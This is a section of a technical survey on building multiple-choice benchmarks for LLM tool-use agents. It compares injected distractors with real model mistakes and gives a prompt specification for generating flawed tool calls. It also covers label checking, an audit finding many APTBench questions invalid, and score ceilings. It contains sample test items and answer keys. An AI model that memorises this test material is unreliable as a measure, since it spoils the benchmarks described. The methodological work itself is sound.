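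Rules also work well for arguments with obvious alternatives. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, a 2026 paper on how errors spread through an agent's work, replaces one important argument with a wrong value that the tool still accepts. For example, it changes London to Manchester, moves a date by 180 days, or swaps one patient's identifier for another's. Rules for search queries are much harder to write, because the program would have to determine which words matter and which alternatives would find the same pages.

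*Feedback That Backfires* (2026) argues for using rules because they keep models comparable. If each model were tested on its own mistakes, larger models would face rarer and harder ones, and model size would be mixed up with question difficulty. A fixed rule gives every model the same items. A language model can also do this by writing the distractors once, provided the test-maker then keeps them unchanged, so the argument counts only against collecting separate mistakes from every tested model.

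A rule-based program that replaces one value leaves the rest of the call identical, while a language model may also shorten the query or reorder the arguments. The two methods can be combined by having the model propose only the new value and a program insert it into a copy of the correct call. The new value is then chosen using context, which a rule does not take into account, and the rest of the call stays the same.

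### One error or several

One error per distractor is usually better. Suppose that a solver notices one fault with probability $p$ and another with probability $q$, independently, and rejects the option if it notices either. The probability of rejection is

$$1 - (1-p)(1-q).$$

Suppose a wrong option contains two faults, and test-takers independently spot the hard one with probability $p = 0.5$ and the easy one with probability $q = 0.9$. They would reject the option with probability $1 - (1 - p)(1 - q) = 0.95$, mostly because of the easy fault, so the result would reveal little about whether they could spot the hard one. A wrong answer is also easier to interpret when the option contains a single error.

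Putting several errors in an option makes it more certain to be wrong. Qin and colleagues require at least two flaws in most of their degraded reports, which is reasonable because one vague sentence might not make a long report worse than the others. But a tool call is short enough that one wrong value can make the whole call wrong.

However, changing one thing at a time creates a pattern across the options. Suppose the correct search is for Gunba's education, and the distractors are searches for Ardzinba's education, Gunba's share of the vote and Gunba's age. Gunba appears in three of the four options, and education appears in two, more than any other subject. A solver could combine the most common name with the most common subject and find the correct option without reading the history.

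A balanced set of options avoids this:

| | Education | Share of the vote |
|---|---|---|
| **Gunba** | Correct | Wrong subject |
| **Ardzinba** | Wrong person | Wrong person and subject |

Each name and subject now appears twice, so counting them doesn't help identify the correct call. However, one distractor has two errors, which seems acceptable when all the options are versions of the same call. Balancing the options this way is less necessary when they also include stopping, opening a page or repeating an earlier call.

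### Who should choose the error type

A generator that can choose the error type can pick one that suits the step, but it may also pick one that is easy to write, such as a malformed call. In their search and page-opening prompts, Qin and colleagues give an open-ended list of errors and don't require the generator to use every type. Only their stopping prompt requires all the types it lists.

Telling the model which type of error to make gives control over the mix of errors. *SeaPO* (2025), a method for making training data from deliberately flawed answers, uses one prompt to introduce a named error and another to check whether it is present. For tool calls, the check would need to include the history, since a checker given only the task and the call would miss a repeated search. Even then, finding the intended error doesn't prove that the option is wrong, since repeating a failed search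 can be reasonable.

Strict quotas would bring back the forced examples. Wang and colleagues did not balance task types and error sources, because filling out the rare ones tended to produce uninformative or artificial-looking negatives. Kim and colleagues pick an error type at random from those that fit the turn, so they never request tool misuse where no tool was called. Cui and colleagues let the generator choose another error if the tool has no unused argument to add. They also forbid invented arguments such as "extra_param", whose name would give the error away. It is probably best to assign an error type that suits the step and let the generator decline if it can't produce a convincing example.

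### One request or separate requests

Requesting all of a question's distractors together uses fewer input tokens than requesting them separately. Qin and colleagues needed 5,155 distractors for their 1,031 questions about research steps, and requesting them one at a time would have meant sending each history five times. A model that writes the whole set also has its earlier options in context, so it can avoid near-copies.

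Requesting each distractor separately lets the test-maker write a different prompt for each type of error, such as a misread result or an early stop, and include examples specific to it. It also makes it easier to replace a single bad distractor. The main risk is that two requests may produce the same wrong search. Listing the earlier distractors in each new request solves this.

The extra processing may be less than it seems. When Wang and colleagues have models judge many trajectories that share the same tools, they put the tool descriptions at the start of every request so that the processing of this shared opening can be reused. A test-maker could similarly put the history first and the instructions for the particular error last.

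### Whether to reveal the answer

Giving the generator the final answer helps it avoid writing an option that is correct, but also lets it use information the agent didn't have at that step. In the Abkhazia example, a generator might write a search for "Saratov agrarian university" at step 2, before any result has mentioned Saratov. A solver could reject this option because of the unexplained name, or choose it based on memorized information about where Gunba studied. Neither choice would show whether the solver had followed the research.

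Kim and colleagues avoid this in three of their four prompts, including the one for tool misuse, by showing the generator only the conversation up to the corrupted turn. The generator then has to infer what the agent still needs, which it may not be able to do for a hard research question. Li and colleagues show the whole correct conversation, which reveals later results as well as the answer.

For research tasks, it seems best to show the generator the answer but forbid it to use facts that aren't yet in the history. A program can check much of this by looking for names and numbers from the answer in the generated calls. For simpler tasks, such as moving an appointment, there is little reason to include the answer, because the request and history usually make clear what the agent needs.

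### A specification for a degradation prompt (author's synthesis)

The following specification combines the most useful parts of these designs. It is a starting point that nobody has tested as a whole. It produces one distractor per request. It is meant for errors that depend on the history, since a program can write malformed calls without a language model.

The generator's prompt should include the tool specifications, the task, the history, the correct next action and any wrong options already written. It should also include the final answer if the generator needs it to judge progress. The prompt should assign one error type that fits the step, with an example of the error and an example of a similar action that would be acceptable.

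**Instructions.**

1. Before writing the action, name the fact in the task or history that makes it wrong now, and describe a situation in which it would be right. If you can't do both, return "none".
2. Write one action with only the assigned error. Don't write anything a competent agent might reasonably do at this step, including the correct action in other words.
3. Keep everything in the correct action that the error doesn't require you to change. Match its format, level of detail and approximate length.
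4. Take names, numbers and identifiers from the task or history, unless the assigned error is an invented value. Don't use facts that appear only in the final answer.
5. Write the plan as the agent would. Don't describe, excuse or hint at the error.
6. Return the error type, the explanation and the action in separate fields that a program can read.

After the model writes the wrong calls, the test builder stores the error type and explanation and removes them from the option. The builder then discards duplicates, calls that break the tool's specification and actions that reveal the answer early. Finally, the builder puts all the plans into the same style and checks that the correct option isn't the one that shares most with the others.

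With a misread result as the assigned error, the generator could return the Ardzinba search in this form:

- **Error type:** misread result
- **Explanation:** The first search shows that Ardzinba lost the election. This search would be right if he had won.
- **Plan:** Search for the new president's educational background
- **Call:** `web_search`, text: "Adgur Ardzinba university education"

The recorded plan for the correct option includes the name Gunba, so the test-maker would also have to replace that name with "the new president". Otherwise, the difference between the two plans could give away the answer.

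## Using mistakes that models really made

A test-maker can ask several models for the right call and keep the wrong answers, instead of asking a language model to write a wrong call. Nobody then has to invent errors or make them sound realistic. However, the test-maker can't control what kind of error each option contains, and needs a way to tell which answers are wrong.

### Mistakes on single requests

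The simplest version uses tasks with no earlier conversation. In *ToolRM*, Agarwal, Abdelaziz and colleagues (2025) describe FC-RewardBench, a set of 1,500 questions for reward models. They started from the single-turn part of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), where each task has a user's request, a list of tools and a known correct call. They gave these tasks to 25 models, from 0.5 billion to 685 billion parameters, and discarded the models' correct answers. For each request, they paired one randomly chosen wrong call with the known correct one.

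A format checker would miss most of these mistakes. In 650 of the 1,500 pairs, an argument has a wrong value, such as 5 players instead of 6. In another 403, the wrong call names the wrong function, and in 245 the answer contains the wrong number of calls. Only 124 wrong answers have a missing required argument, an argument of the wrong type, an unexpected argument or a badly formatted output, but faults like these four make up most of Cui and colleagues' checklist.

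But mistakes that models really made don't always depend on earlier steps. These tasks have none, so a solver needs only the request and the tool descriptions.

It also matters which models made the mistakes. Two versions of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a tiny model, supplied 687 of the 1,500 wrong calls. Weak models make more mistakes, so a random sample of all the mistakes comes largely from them. Limiting each model's share would have prevented this.

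In *One Model to Critique Them All*, Li, Tu and colleagues (2025) say these wrong calls are "too trivial" to challenge strong reward models. The wrong answers in their own test, TRBench-BFCL, come from seven much stronger models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The test has 2,983 pairs from 1,397 tasks and covers 20 types of error. The answers came from published records of the models' BFCL runs, so collecting them required very few resources.

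TRBench-BFCL also includes multi-turn tasks. In these, it is easy to find the turn that went wrong but hard to pinpoint the call, so one option is everything the model did in that turn and the other is everything the reference solution does there. The two options may differ in several ways, which makes a wrong choice harder to interpret than in a question about one call.

TRBench-BFCL seems harder than FC-RewardBench, but its stricter scoring could explain much of the difference in scores. All six language models that Agarwal and colleagues tried as judges scored above 80% on FC-RewardBench, while the best general-purpose model on TRBench-BFCL, Claude Sonnet 4, scored 64.2%. Li, Tu and colleagues show each TRBench-BFCL pair twice, in both orders, and count it only if the model is right both times. A judge that was right 80% of the time, independently in each order, would score $0.8^2 = 64\%$.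 The variation within TRBench-BFCL is better evidence that it is harder, since Claude Sonnet 4 scored 81.0% on the simplest single-turn tasks and 41.0% on the multi-turn ones.

### Mistakes partway through a task

ToolPRMBench, Li and colleagues' test for reward models, has just under a thousand questions drawn from four existing tool-use benchmarks. Each question covers a single step and includes a history. Li and colleagues collect the wrong actions in two ways.

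In offline sampling, the model never leaves the correct path:

1. Cut a correct trajectory at step $t$, which gives the history $h_t^*$.
2. Ask a model $\pi$ for the next action, $\tilde{a}_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid h_t^*)$.
3. Compare its tool name and main arguments with those of the recorded action, $a_t^*$. If the two actions are equivalent, discard the sample. Otherwise, $a_t^*$ is the correct option and $\tilde{a}_t$ is the distractor.
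4. Go on to the next step of the recorded trajectory. The sampled action never runs.

Each question made this way isolates one decision. But step 3 only checks whether an action differs from the recorded one, and a different action can still be correct. For example, a rule that compares arguments could turn a reworded search such as "Gunba alma mater" into a distractor. Li and colleagues have three other models vote on every pair to catch such cases.

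In online sampling, the model attempts the whole task:

1. Let the model work from the beginning, with its tools really running.
2. Check the outcome with the benchmark's own measure, and keep only the failed attempts.
3. Give a failed attempt to a second language model, the annotator, together with a correct trajectory or a list of milestones. The annotator finds the first incorrect step, $t_{\text{err}}$.
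4. Have the annotator write a corrected action for that step. This becomes the correct option, and the model's own action becomes the distractor.

The history in these questions is everything the model did before its first mistake, including any detours. This is closer than a tidy reference trajectory to the input a reward model would get in use. Here a language model writes the correct options, rather than the wrong ones as in degradation, so any sign of artificial writing would point to the correct answer.

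Sampling can find mistakes that a list of error types might miss. For example, a user asks an agent to find the files with "test" in their names, then copy some of them into a folder called `backup_tests`. The agent finds the files and calls `cp`, the copying tool, with their paths. This would work on an ordinary command line, but this version of `cp` handles only files in the current directory, so the agent should have changed directory first. To reject the call, the solver has to read the tool's description and work out the agent's current directory from the history.

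The results on the BFCL questions are puzzling, though. GPT-5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored between 40.8% and 45.9%, which is worse than guessing. The same models scored 87% to 92% on the questions from the GTA benchmark. A 4-billion-parameter model that Li and colleagues had trained partly on other BFCL questions scored 86.4%. Perhaps strong models tend to make the same mistakes, like the one with `cp`, and training on the same tools corrects them. The annotator's corrections may also follow a pattern that a model can learn in training, or some of the labels may be wrong.

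### Letting software tests decide

In programming tasks, a test-maker can check whether an action is wrong by running it. Yu and colleagues, most of them at NVIDIA, do this in Patch MCQ, a test where the task is to pick the working edit from four options.

They begin with a successful trajectory on a software issue. Let $C$ be the set of steps that change the code and $P_{\leq T}$ the combined change after step $T$. The verifier $V$ is the task's own test suite, with $V = 1$ if the tests pass and $V = 0$ if they fail. The decisive step is the first one after which the tests pass:

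$$T^* = \min\{T \in C : V(P_{\leq T}) = 1\}$$

The recorded action at this step, $y^*$, is the correct option. The solver sees only the steps before it.

Other models then receive the same history and write their own next action. Let $\mathcal{Y}$ be the set of these candidates, and let $P \,\|\, y$ mean the result of applying action $y$ on top of the change $P$. The possible distractors are the candidates that leave the tests failing:

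$$\mathcal{Y}^- = \{y \in \mathcal{Y} : V(P_{\leq T^*-1} \,\|\, y) = 0\}$$

Suppose an agent edits the code at steps 6, 9, 14 and 17. The tests fail after steps 6 and 9 and pass after step 14, and step 17 only tidies the code. The decisive step is 14, so the solver sees steps 1 to 13. If seven other models attempt step 14 and four of their edits fail the tests, any three of those four can serve as distractors.

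The decisive step is a sensible place to ask the question because it is the only step where the test results are evidence that the recorded action was right. No earlier action made the tests pass, so choosing one might just be imitating that particular agent. Later actions may be unrelated to the repair.

Yu and colleagues made 756 questions from 392 tasks in DeepSWE, a recent coding benchmark, and 576 questions from 249 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The correct options come from GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3, and the wrong options come from seven other models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.7 Flash.

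Running the tests takes the most resources, because each check needs a fresh copy of the repository, a replay of the recorded steps and a full test run. Yu and colleagues therefore search for the decisive step by bisection. They first confirm that the tests pass at the end, then test the middle code change. They repeat this on whichever half must contain the switch from failing to passing. With 16 code changes, this takes 5 test runs instead of up to 16.

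Bisection assumes that the tests keep passing after they first pass. If an agent fixed the bug, broke the code and fixed it again, the search might find the second fix instead of the first. The question would still be sound, because the search always ends at a code change that makes failing tests pass.

A crashed test suite must not count as a failed one, or a working edit could end up as a distractor. Yu and colleagues record crashes separately and discard those trials. They also stop a replay if any command doesn't match the recording, since the history would then no longer describe the files accurately.

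**An action can be a good next step and still fail the tests, because they only check whether the repair is finished.** If a bug needs changes in two files, an edit that correctly changes one of them still fails. That edit would be a fair distractor in a question about which edit resolves the issue, but not in one about what the agent should do next. The method also can't produce questions about most of what a coding agent does, such as reading files, running scripts or deciding to stop. Few tasks outside programming have a verifier this dependable.

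Qin and colleagues also use failed code for some of APTBench. In some questions, the solver picks the patch that fixes a bug, and in others, the test that reproduces it. Several language models wrote candidates for both, and the ones that didn't work became the distractors. The correct options are the reference patches that come with the benchmark, so a solver might do well by distinguishing the project's own code from model-written code. In Patch MCQ, by contrast, models wrote all the options. APTBench's issue-fixing plan questions use later steps of the trajectory instead of failed code.

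| Test | History | Distractor | How the test-maker knows it is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agarwal and colleagues, FC-RewardBench | None | A model's call | It doesn't match the known answer |
| Li, Tu and colleagues, TRBench-BFCL | None, or earlier turns | A model's answer or whole turn | It fails BFCL's own checks |
| Li and colleagues, offline sampling | Correct trajectory | A model's next action | It differs from the recorded action, and other models judge it worse |
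| Li and colleagues, online sampling | The model's own attempt | The first incorrect action | The attempt failed, an annotator blamed this step, and other models agree |
| Yu and colleagues, Patch MCQ | Successful trajectory up to the decisive step | A model's edit | The software tests fail |

### Control, rare errors and cost

When test-makers collect real mistakes, they get each type only as often as models make it. In FC-RewardBench, 21 of the 1,500 wrong calls have an unexpected argument. At that rate, a test-maker who wanted 200 examples would have to collect about 14,000 wrong calls, and many more calls in total, since models also get many right. Rare but serious errors, such as deleting something the user wanted to keep, would also take many calls to collect. With degradation, the test-maker can request either kind of error directly.

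Sampling from weaker models produces mistakes faster, but they may be mistakes that no deployed agent would make. When collecting training data from public datasets, Agarwal and colleagues instead replaced the names of tools and arguments with random strings, so that models couldn't recite memorized answers. This is useful for datasets that models have already seen, but a meaningful name often helps a model choose the right tool, so the mistakes it makes without one may not be typical.

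Injecting an error also means that its type is known in advance. *Aegis* (2025), a method for producing failures in teams of agents, starts from a successful run and plans which agent should fail and how. It then either alters that agent's input or replaces its output. A real mistake has to be classified afterwards, and one wrong edit may reasonably fit several types.

Using real mistakes can also skew the scores of the models that supplied them. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro supplied wrong answers for TRBench-BFCL, and Li, Tu and colleagues also tested both models as judges. Each therefore faced some of its own mistakes, which it presumably found more convincing than other models did. Benchmark developers who record the source of every distractor can easily check for this by scoring each model again without the questions built on its own mistakes.

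Correct options can create the opposite bias. Some of the correct options in Patch MCQ come from Kimi K3, and Yu and colleagues tested ten models that included Kimi K2, an older base model from the same family. Kimi K2 had the highest score on the SWE-bench Verified questions, 59.7%, when the models answered without reasoning first. Its score fell to 52.3% with reasoning. Familiar style is one possible explanation, but there is no direct evidence for it.

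Degradation is usually cheaper than collecting real mistakes, because every request is meant to produce a wrong action. A strong model asked for the right action often gives it, which leaves the test-maker without a wrong option. Collecting whole attempts costs even more. But much of the expense of Patch MCQ comes from checking the options, and invented errors need checking too. A test-maker with a working verifier could corrupt the correct edit in a chosen way and run the result through the same tests. That would give control over the error and good evidence that the option is wrong.

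### Injected and natural errors compared

Injecting errors is cheaper than collecting natural ones, and it would be the obvious choice if the two kinds of error behaved alike. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 compare them directly, but in related tasks rather than in multiple-choice questions about the next tool call.

The most favorable result for injection comes from *DataTrace* (2026), a test in which agents trace problems in data pipelines to their causes. On injected faults, GPT-5 found the cause 43% of the time, GPT-5 mini 19% and GPT-4o mini 11%. On faults from real incidents, the figures were 70%, 45% and 10%. The models rank in the same order on both sets, but three models would do so by chance one time in six, and there were only ten real incidents. The kinds of fault in the two sets had no measurable overlap. Almost all the real faults were mistakes in logic that caused no visible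 error, while the injected ones included structural faults, some of which caused visible errors. Injection therefore added kinds of fault that were missing from the real incidents, but it didn't reproduce the usual ones.

*Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) examines benchmarks in which a judge reads the record of a failed run and finds the faulty step. One of these, AFTraj, has 108 injected failures and 55 natural ones in its test set. A more troubling comparison in the paper concerns how injected errors are worded. It compares GPT-4.1, which saw everything up to the current turn, with a simple classifier that saw only the words of the current turn.

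| Method | Injected failures found | Natural failures found |
|---|---|---|
| Word classifier, current turn only | 65.7% | 20.0% |
| GPT-4.1, all turns so far | 48.1% | 54.5% |

The two groups contain different tasks, so this result doesn't establish that injected errors are easier to detect without context than natural ones. All the coding failures are injected, and most failures in agent tasks are natural. When only agent tasks are counted, the classifier's advantage on injected failures shrinks from 45.7 points to 12.5, which is too small to be reliable with 68 cases.

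Xu and Gao therefore ran a further experiment on 468 failures in agent tasks. They compared a classifier that used words with one that used only features such as a turn's position and length. The word classifier scored higher on injected errors (64.2% against 44.6%) but lower on natural ones (58.1% against 63.1%). Injected errors seem to have telltale wording, though the first comparison exaggerates its effect.

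In another benchmark, Who&When Pro, the wording alone was enough to find the faulty step. Its makers had injected each error by adding an instruction to the agent's prompt at one step. For one agent system, a word classifier that looked at each step in isolation found the faulty step in all 311 runs. When Xu and Gao removed the agent's written reasoning, accuracy fell to 21.2%, so the clues were mostly in the reasoning rather than the action. For a second system, accuracy without the reasoning was still 72.1%.

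This is a warning for tests that include the agent's plan in each option. It also suggests that banning suspicious phrases, as Qin and colleagues do in their prompts, may not be enough. The classifier still scored 98.4% after recurring phrases such as "repetitive loop" were deleted from the 311 runs, and its strongest clues were ordinary words like "already", "so" and "now".

Models can also respond differently to injected errors than to natural ones when the mistakes are the same. Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, trained small models to detect and correct errors in multiplication and Sudoku. They studied the mistakes models made in multiplication and wrote a program to imitate them. The program could exactly reproduce 99% of a sample of Gemma 3's real errors. After training, Gemma 3 detected 83% of injected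 multiplication errors but only 20% of errors made by a version of Gemma 3 trained without injected errors. For Qwen2.5 on Sudoku, the figures were 94% and 8%.

Wu and colleagues conclude that a model's errors depend on context, so imitating them means also reproducing the circumstances in which they occur. A model tends to go wrong where the wrong answer looks right to it, whereas a random wrong digit can appear anywhere. Tool calls may well be similar. A needless search could be obvious at a random step but tempting after a confusing result. The real errors in this experiment also came from a model closely related to the one that had to detect them, so another model might have found them easier to detect.

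The training experiment by Li and colleagues is weaker evidence for injected errors than it may seem. Its relative gains of over 22% on GTA are probably over the untrained model, which scored 63.5%. They can't be over the reward models trained on real mistakes, because the best of those already scored 84.7%, and 22% more would exceed 100%. If the baseline is the untrained model, the experiment shows that training on injected errors can be better than no training, but not that injected errors are as good as real ones.

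### Combining the two

Injected errors vary widely in quality. *BuggyMLE* (2026), which plants bugs in machine-learning code, rates each bug for realism from 1 to 5. The lowest-rated bugs are open sabotage with made-up comments to justify it, while the highest-rated look like honest mistakes, such as submitting the order in which items would be sorted instead of each item's rank. A test-maker could rate corrupted tool calls the same way and discard the least realistic.

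Real mistakes can also serve as templates for invented ones. *CORRECT* (2025), which presents a method for recognizing errors in teams of agents, creates new errors from a small set of failed runs that people had annotated. It matches each successful run with the most similar failed run and uses the failed run as the pattern for a new error. For tool calls, a test-maker could sample a few hundred real mistakes, note what the agent had just seen before each one, and generate similar errors at similar moments. This would keep much of the control that comes from corrupting correct calls and put the errors where models are likely to make them.

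A test that uses both natural and injected failures should report a separate score for each. On AFTraj, 66.3% of the failures are injected, and at that proportion the word classifier and GPT-4.1 tie at 50.3%. The word classifier does better on injected failures and GPT-4.1 does better on natural ones, so a different proportion would break the tie. The method with the best overall score, a classifier that reads a language model's internal activations, leads DeepSeek V4 Pro only if more than 63.0% of the failures are injected, so a slightly lower share would have put another method first.

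## Checking that the marked answer is right and the others are wrong

A multiple-choice question can have two kinds of label error. The test may mark a wrong action as correct, so a good solver loses the point. It may also mark an acceptable action as wrong, which leaves a good solver with two good options and no way to tell which one the test-maker intended.

Degradation invites the second error. A wrong option from an unrelated task would almost never work by accident. A corrupted call starts out as a working call, and a small change can leave it working. Suppose the generator needs a distractor for step 2 of the Abkhazia trajectory, where the recorded action is a search for "Badra Gunba university education", and it returns this:

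- **Plan:** Find out more about the new president
- **Call:** `web_search`, text: "Badra Gunba biography"

The generator may have produced this as a search too vague to help. But all four results that mentioned Gunba's studies came from short accounts of his life, so a search for his biography would probably find them too. Qin and colleagues give searches with similar keywords as an example of equally plausible next steps.

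The more distractors a question has, the more likely it is that at least one is an acceptable answer. If each distractor independently has a 3% chance of being acceptable, a question with five distractors has a $1 - 0.97^5 \approx 14\%$ chance of containing at least one acceptable distractor.

A task may also have more than one suitable tool. *Quantitative Certification of Agentic Tool Selection* (Yeon, Chaudhary and Singh, 2025) treats the tool a benchmark lists as correct as one of possibly several satisfactory tools, and lets a judge accept the others. A multiple-choice test fixes the correct letter in advance, so its scoring can't give credit for another satisfactory tool.

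### Poor steps in successful trajectories

The correct option usually comes straight from a successful trajectory, but a trajectory can succeed even if some of its steps were unhelpful. Suppose the agent had spent step 2 opening the page about Abkhazia's relations with Russia, learned nothing about Gunba's education, and then searched for it. The final answer would have been the same. Since Qin and colleagues use every step, the test would mark opening that page as correct.

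The distractors could make this worse. When the recorded step opens a page, one error on the generator's list is to skip the page and search for the next thing. Here that would be the search for Gunba's education, which is what the agent should have done, so a model that chose this better step over the recorded detour would be marked wrong.

Some indirect evidence suggests that ordinary steps make less reliable answers. Yu and colleagues measured the probability base models assigned to the recorded actions. Averaged over all steps, this measure had a rank correlation of 0.915 with the trained models' later performance. Using only the decisive step, where the software tests first pass, raised the correlation to 0.964. This fits the idea that many steps reflect one agent's habits, but with ten models, a difference this small could be due to chance.

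A correct option written by a language model needs at least as much checking. Li and colleagues warn that the annotator in their online sampling may blame the wrong step or propose a wrong correction.

### Checking the end of the trajectory

The weakest of the usual checks covers only the end of the trajectory. The filter that Qin and colleagues applied to their research trajectories has this limit, even with its human stage. It doesn't check individual steps, and it can't check the distractors because they don't exist yet. A test-maker can extend the check to steps by asking whether anything later in the trajectory, including the answer, uses what a step found. The detour to the page about Russia would fail. Some reasonable steps would also fail, such as a search that found nothing, but losing a few good questions does little harm.

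### Asking other models to judge

Li and colleagues check each pair of options by showing GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 the history and both actions, and asking each model whether the action marked correct is strictly better than the other. They keep a pair if all three say yes and discard it if all three say no. When the votes are split, people check some of the pairs. On 100 randomly chosen pairs that had passed, the result agreed with human judgment 96% of the time.

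That is a good result, but with a sample of only 100, the true rate could be anywhere from about 90% to 98%. It is also an average over four quite different sources of questions, and the vote seems to have worked less well on those from BFCL, the function-calling benchmark. When Li and colleagues later tested two of the voters on the finished questions, GPT-5 chose the marked action in 44.1% of the BFCL pairs and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 45.9%.

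These scores are hard to reconcile with the votes. If at least two of the three voters had approved every pair, then GPT-5 or Claude Haiku 4.5 must have approved each one, and their scores would add up to at least 100% if they answered as they had voted. They add up to 90%. Perhaps people kept many pairs that most of the models had rejected. Or perhaps the models judged differently when they weren't told which action was supposed to be better, since asking a voter "is this action better?" can give away the expected answer.

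The easy remedy is to hide from the judge which option is marked correct. The judge should see the options in random order and list every one that a competent agent might reasonably choose. Asking for a full list also suits questions with several distractors, since asking only for the best option wouldn't reveal a second acceptable one.

Hiding the label doesn't help when the judges share a mistake. Suppose each of three judges wrongly approves 10% of bad questions. If their mistakes are independent, all three approve a bad question only 0.1% of the time. If they always make the same mistakes, all three approve it 10% of the time, the same as one judge alone.

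The generator can share the mistake too. A model that considers any broad search wasteful may write the biography search as a distractor, then reject it for the same reason when asked to judge it. Using a judge from another company helps, but perhaps not enough, since models from three companies scored below chance on the BFCL pairs. Either the labels are right and these models share a misunderstanding, so a vote among them would be a poor check, or the labels are wrong and the vote failed to catch them.

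Human labels are imperfect too. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) reports that experts who labelled the same trajectories for a web-agent benchmark agreed on 89.3% of them. By comparison, 96% agreement looks high, though judging a whole trajectory is probably harder than comparing two actions.

A fuller report of a model vote would give results for each kind of label. In *FeatureArc* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, three models labelled stages of the agents' work, and people labelled 180 of those stages without seeing the models' answers. The paper gives an agreement rate and confidence interval for each label, with rates from 89.4% to 100%. Agreement among the three models on six labels ranged from 0.80 to 0.94, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is complete agreement. A test-maker could report these figures for each error type, since a judge that reliably spots a premature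 stop may be poor at spotting a needless search.

### Running the options

The strongest check is to carry out each option and test the result with a verifier, as Yu and colleagues do in Patch MCQ. The wording of an option doesn't affect the verifier's result, and neither do a language model's misconceptions, unless a language model wrote the tests.

But software tests can be wrong in two ways, and each produces one of the label errors:

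- **Tests that are too strict** reject working code because it lacks some detail that the task never mentioned. A good edit then becomes a distractor.
- **Tests that cover too little** accept incomplete repairs. An edit that leaves part of the problem unsolved can then become the marked answer.

Neither fault is rare. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes the company's audit of SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark with 731 public coding tasks. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks as possibly faulty. AI agents investigated these tasks, with a researcher making the final judgment, and found 200 broken. In a separate review, five software engineers examined each flagged task and found 249 broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken and no longer recommends using it. Some of the faults are in the task descriptions rather than the tests. These can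 also spoil a multiple-choice question, because the solver has to guess what the tests require.

The engineers named low coverage as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, compared with 4.1% for the agents. People reviewed only the flagged tasks, so both counts leave out any fault the filter missed.

One of Patch MCQ's two question sets comes from SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI had already stopped using, partly because of faults in the benchmark's design. Verifiers outside programming also have gaps. For example, τ-bench tests customer-service agents by checking the final state of a database, and *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* notes that this can miss violations of company policy.

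### The audit of APTBench

Yu and colleagues audited 1,682 of APTBench's multiple-choice questions about software. With help from an AI agent, they wrote a rubric for checking whether the marked answer is correct and whether any other option is also correct. An automated reviewer applied the rubric to every question, running code and inspecting the repository where necessary. The reviewer classified a question as invalid if the marked answer was not the only correct one.

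| What the solver chooses | Where the wrong options come from | Questions | Invalid | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A repair for a bug | Models' repairs that failed | 232 | 63 | 27.2% |
| The agent's next plan | The agent's later plans | 243 | 81 | 33.3% |
| A test that reproduces a bug | Models' tests that failed to reproduce it | 1,060 | 450 | 42.5% |
| A solution to a setup error | Corrupted versions of the correct solution | 147 | 133 | 90.5% |
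| **All audited questions** | | **1,682** | **727** | **43.2%** |

Only the questions about setup errors use degradation. In the other three groups combined, the audit found 594 of 1,535 questions invalid, or 38.7%. **A rate of 90.5% against 38.7% looks damning for degradation, but part of the problem arose before anyone corrupted anything.**

To make the setup-error questions, Qin and colleagues collected resolved issues from GitHub, where users report problems with software. A language model summarized the most upvoted reply to each issue as a list of steps, which became the correct option. A language model then made the distractors by removing, adding or reordering steps.

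In question 67, the user asks how some data from the SceneNN collection was processed, but the marked answer is to reinstall the `torch_scatter` software library. That doesn't answer the question, and changing the distractors wouldn't fix it. Perhaps the most popular reply in the thread was about someone else's problem.

The degradation step could easily have added errors, since swapping two independent installation steps or leaving out an optional one leaves the answer correct. But the audit doesn't count questions whose marked answer is wrong separately from questions with several right answers, so there is no way to tell how many of the 133 invalid questions are due to degradation.

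The other published example, question 66 of the planning set, is simpler. Options A and C are both "I need to run the script again", but only A earns the point. An agent that reruns a script several times will have the same plan at several steps, so a later plan can match the correct one. A program that compares the options as text would have caught the duplicate.

The audit has weaknesses too. An automated reviewer made the judgments, and it could have the same faults as any model judge. Yu and colleagues report no comparison with human reviewers. They also had a reason to look for problems, since they were presenting Patch MCQ as a stricter alternative.

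Qin and colleagues ran the distractors in the questions about repairs and about tests for bugs, and all of them failed. Yet the audit found 513 of these 1,292 questions (39.7%) invalid. Either failing a check is weaker evidence that an option is wrong than it seems, or the reviewer was too harsh. Patch MCQ also uses failed edits as distractors, so it would be worth applying the same rubric to it.

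Yu and colleagues didn't audit the questions about research steps or setup plans, whose distractors also come from degradation, so the error rate in those questions is unknown. The 90.5% figure is a poor guide to the research-step questions because their correct options come from agents' trajectories instead of summaries of online discussions.

As of early December 2026, Qin and colleagues don't appear to have published a reply or a correction. Other developers had relied on the benchmark before the audit. *Youtu-LLM* (2025) added mathematics and tool-use questions to it, and *SPT* (2026), which studies training data for agents, follows the benchmark's official procedure for software and research tasks.

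### How label errors limit the top score

Suppose the test marks a wrong answer in a share $w$ of the questions, and a share $d$ has a correct marked answer plus one other acceptable option. A perfect solver gets no points on the first group. On the second, it has no reason to prefer either good option, so it gets half the points. It answers all the remaining questions correctly, for an expected score of

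$$(1 - w - d) + \frac{d}{2} = 1 - w - \frac{d}{2}.$$

If $w$ is 4% and $d$ is 10%, a perfect solver scores about 91%, so a model that scores 90% may have almost no room to improve on the test.

The audit gives only the total share of invalid questions, which is roughly $w + d$, so the ceiling is known only as a range. It is lowest if every invalid question has a wrong marked answer, and highest if they all have a second acceptable option. The table compares these ceilings with the best score that Qin and colleagues report for any base model.

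| What the solver chooses | Lowest ceiling | Highest ceiling | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A repair for a bug | 72.8% | 86.4% | 66.0% |
| The agent's next plan | 66.7% | 83.3% | 60.9% |
| A test that reproduces a bug | 57.5% | 78.8% | 29.2% |
| A solution to a setup error | 9.5% | 54.8% | 85.7% |

In the first two rows, the best model is closer to the ceiling than it appears from its score. In the third, no model came near the ceiling, so something other than label errors must have lowered the scores.

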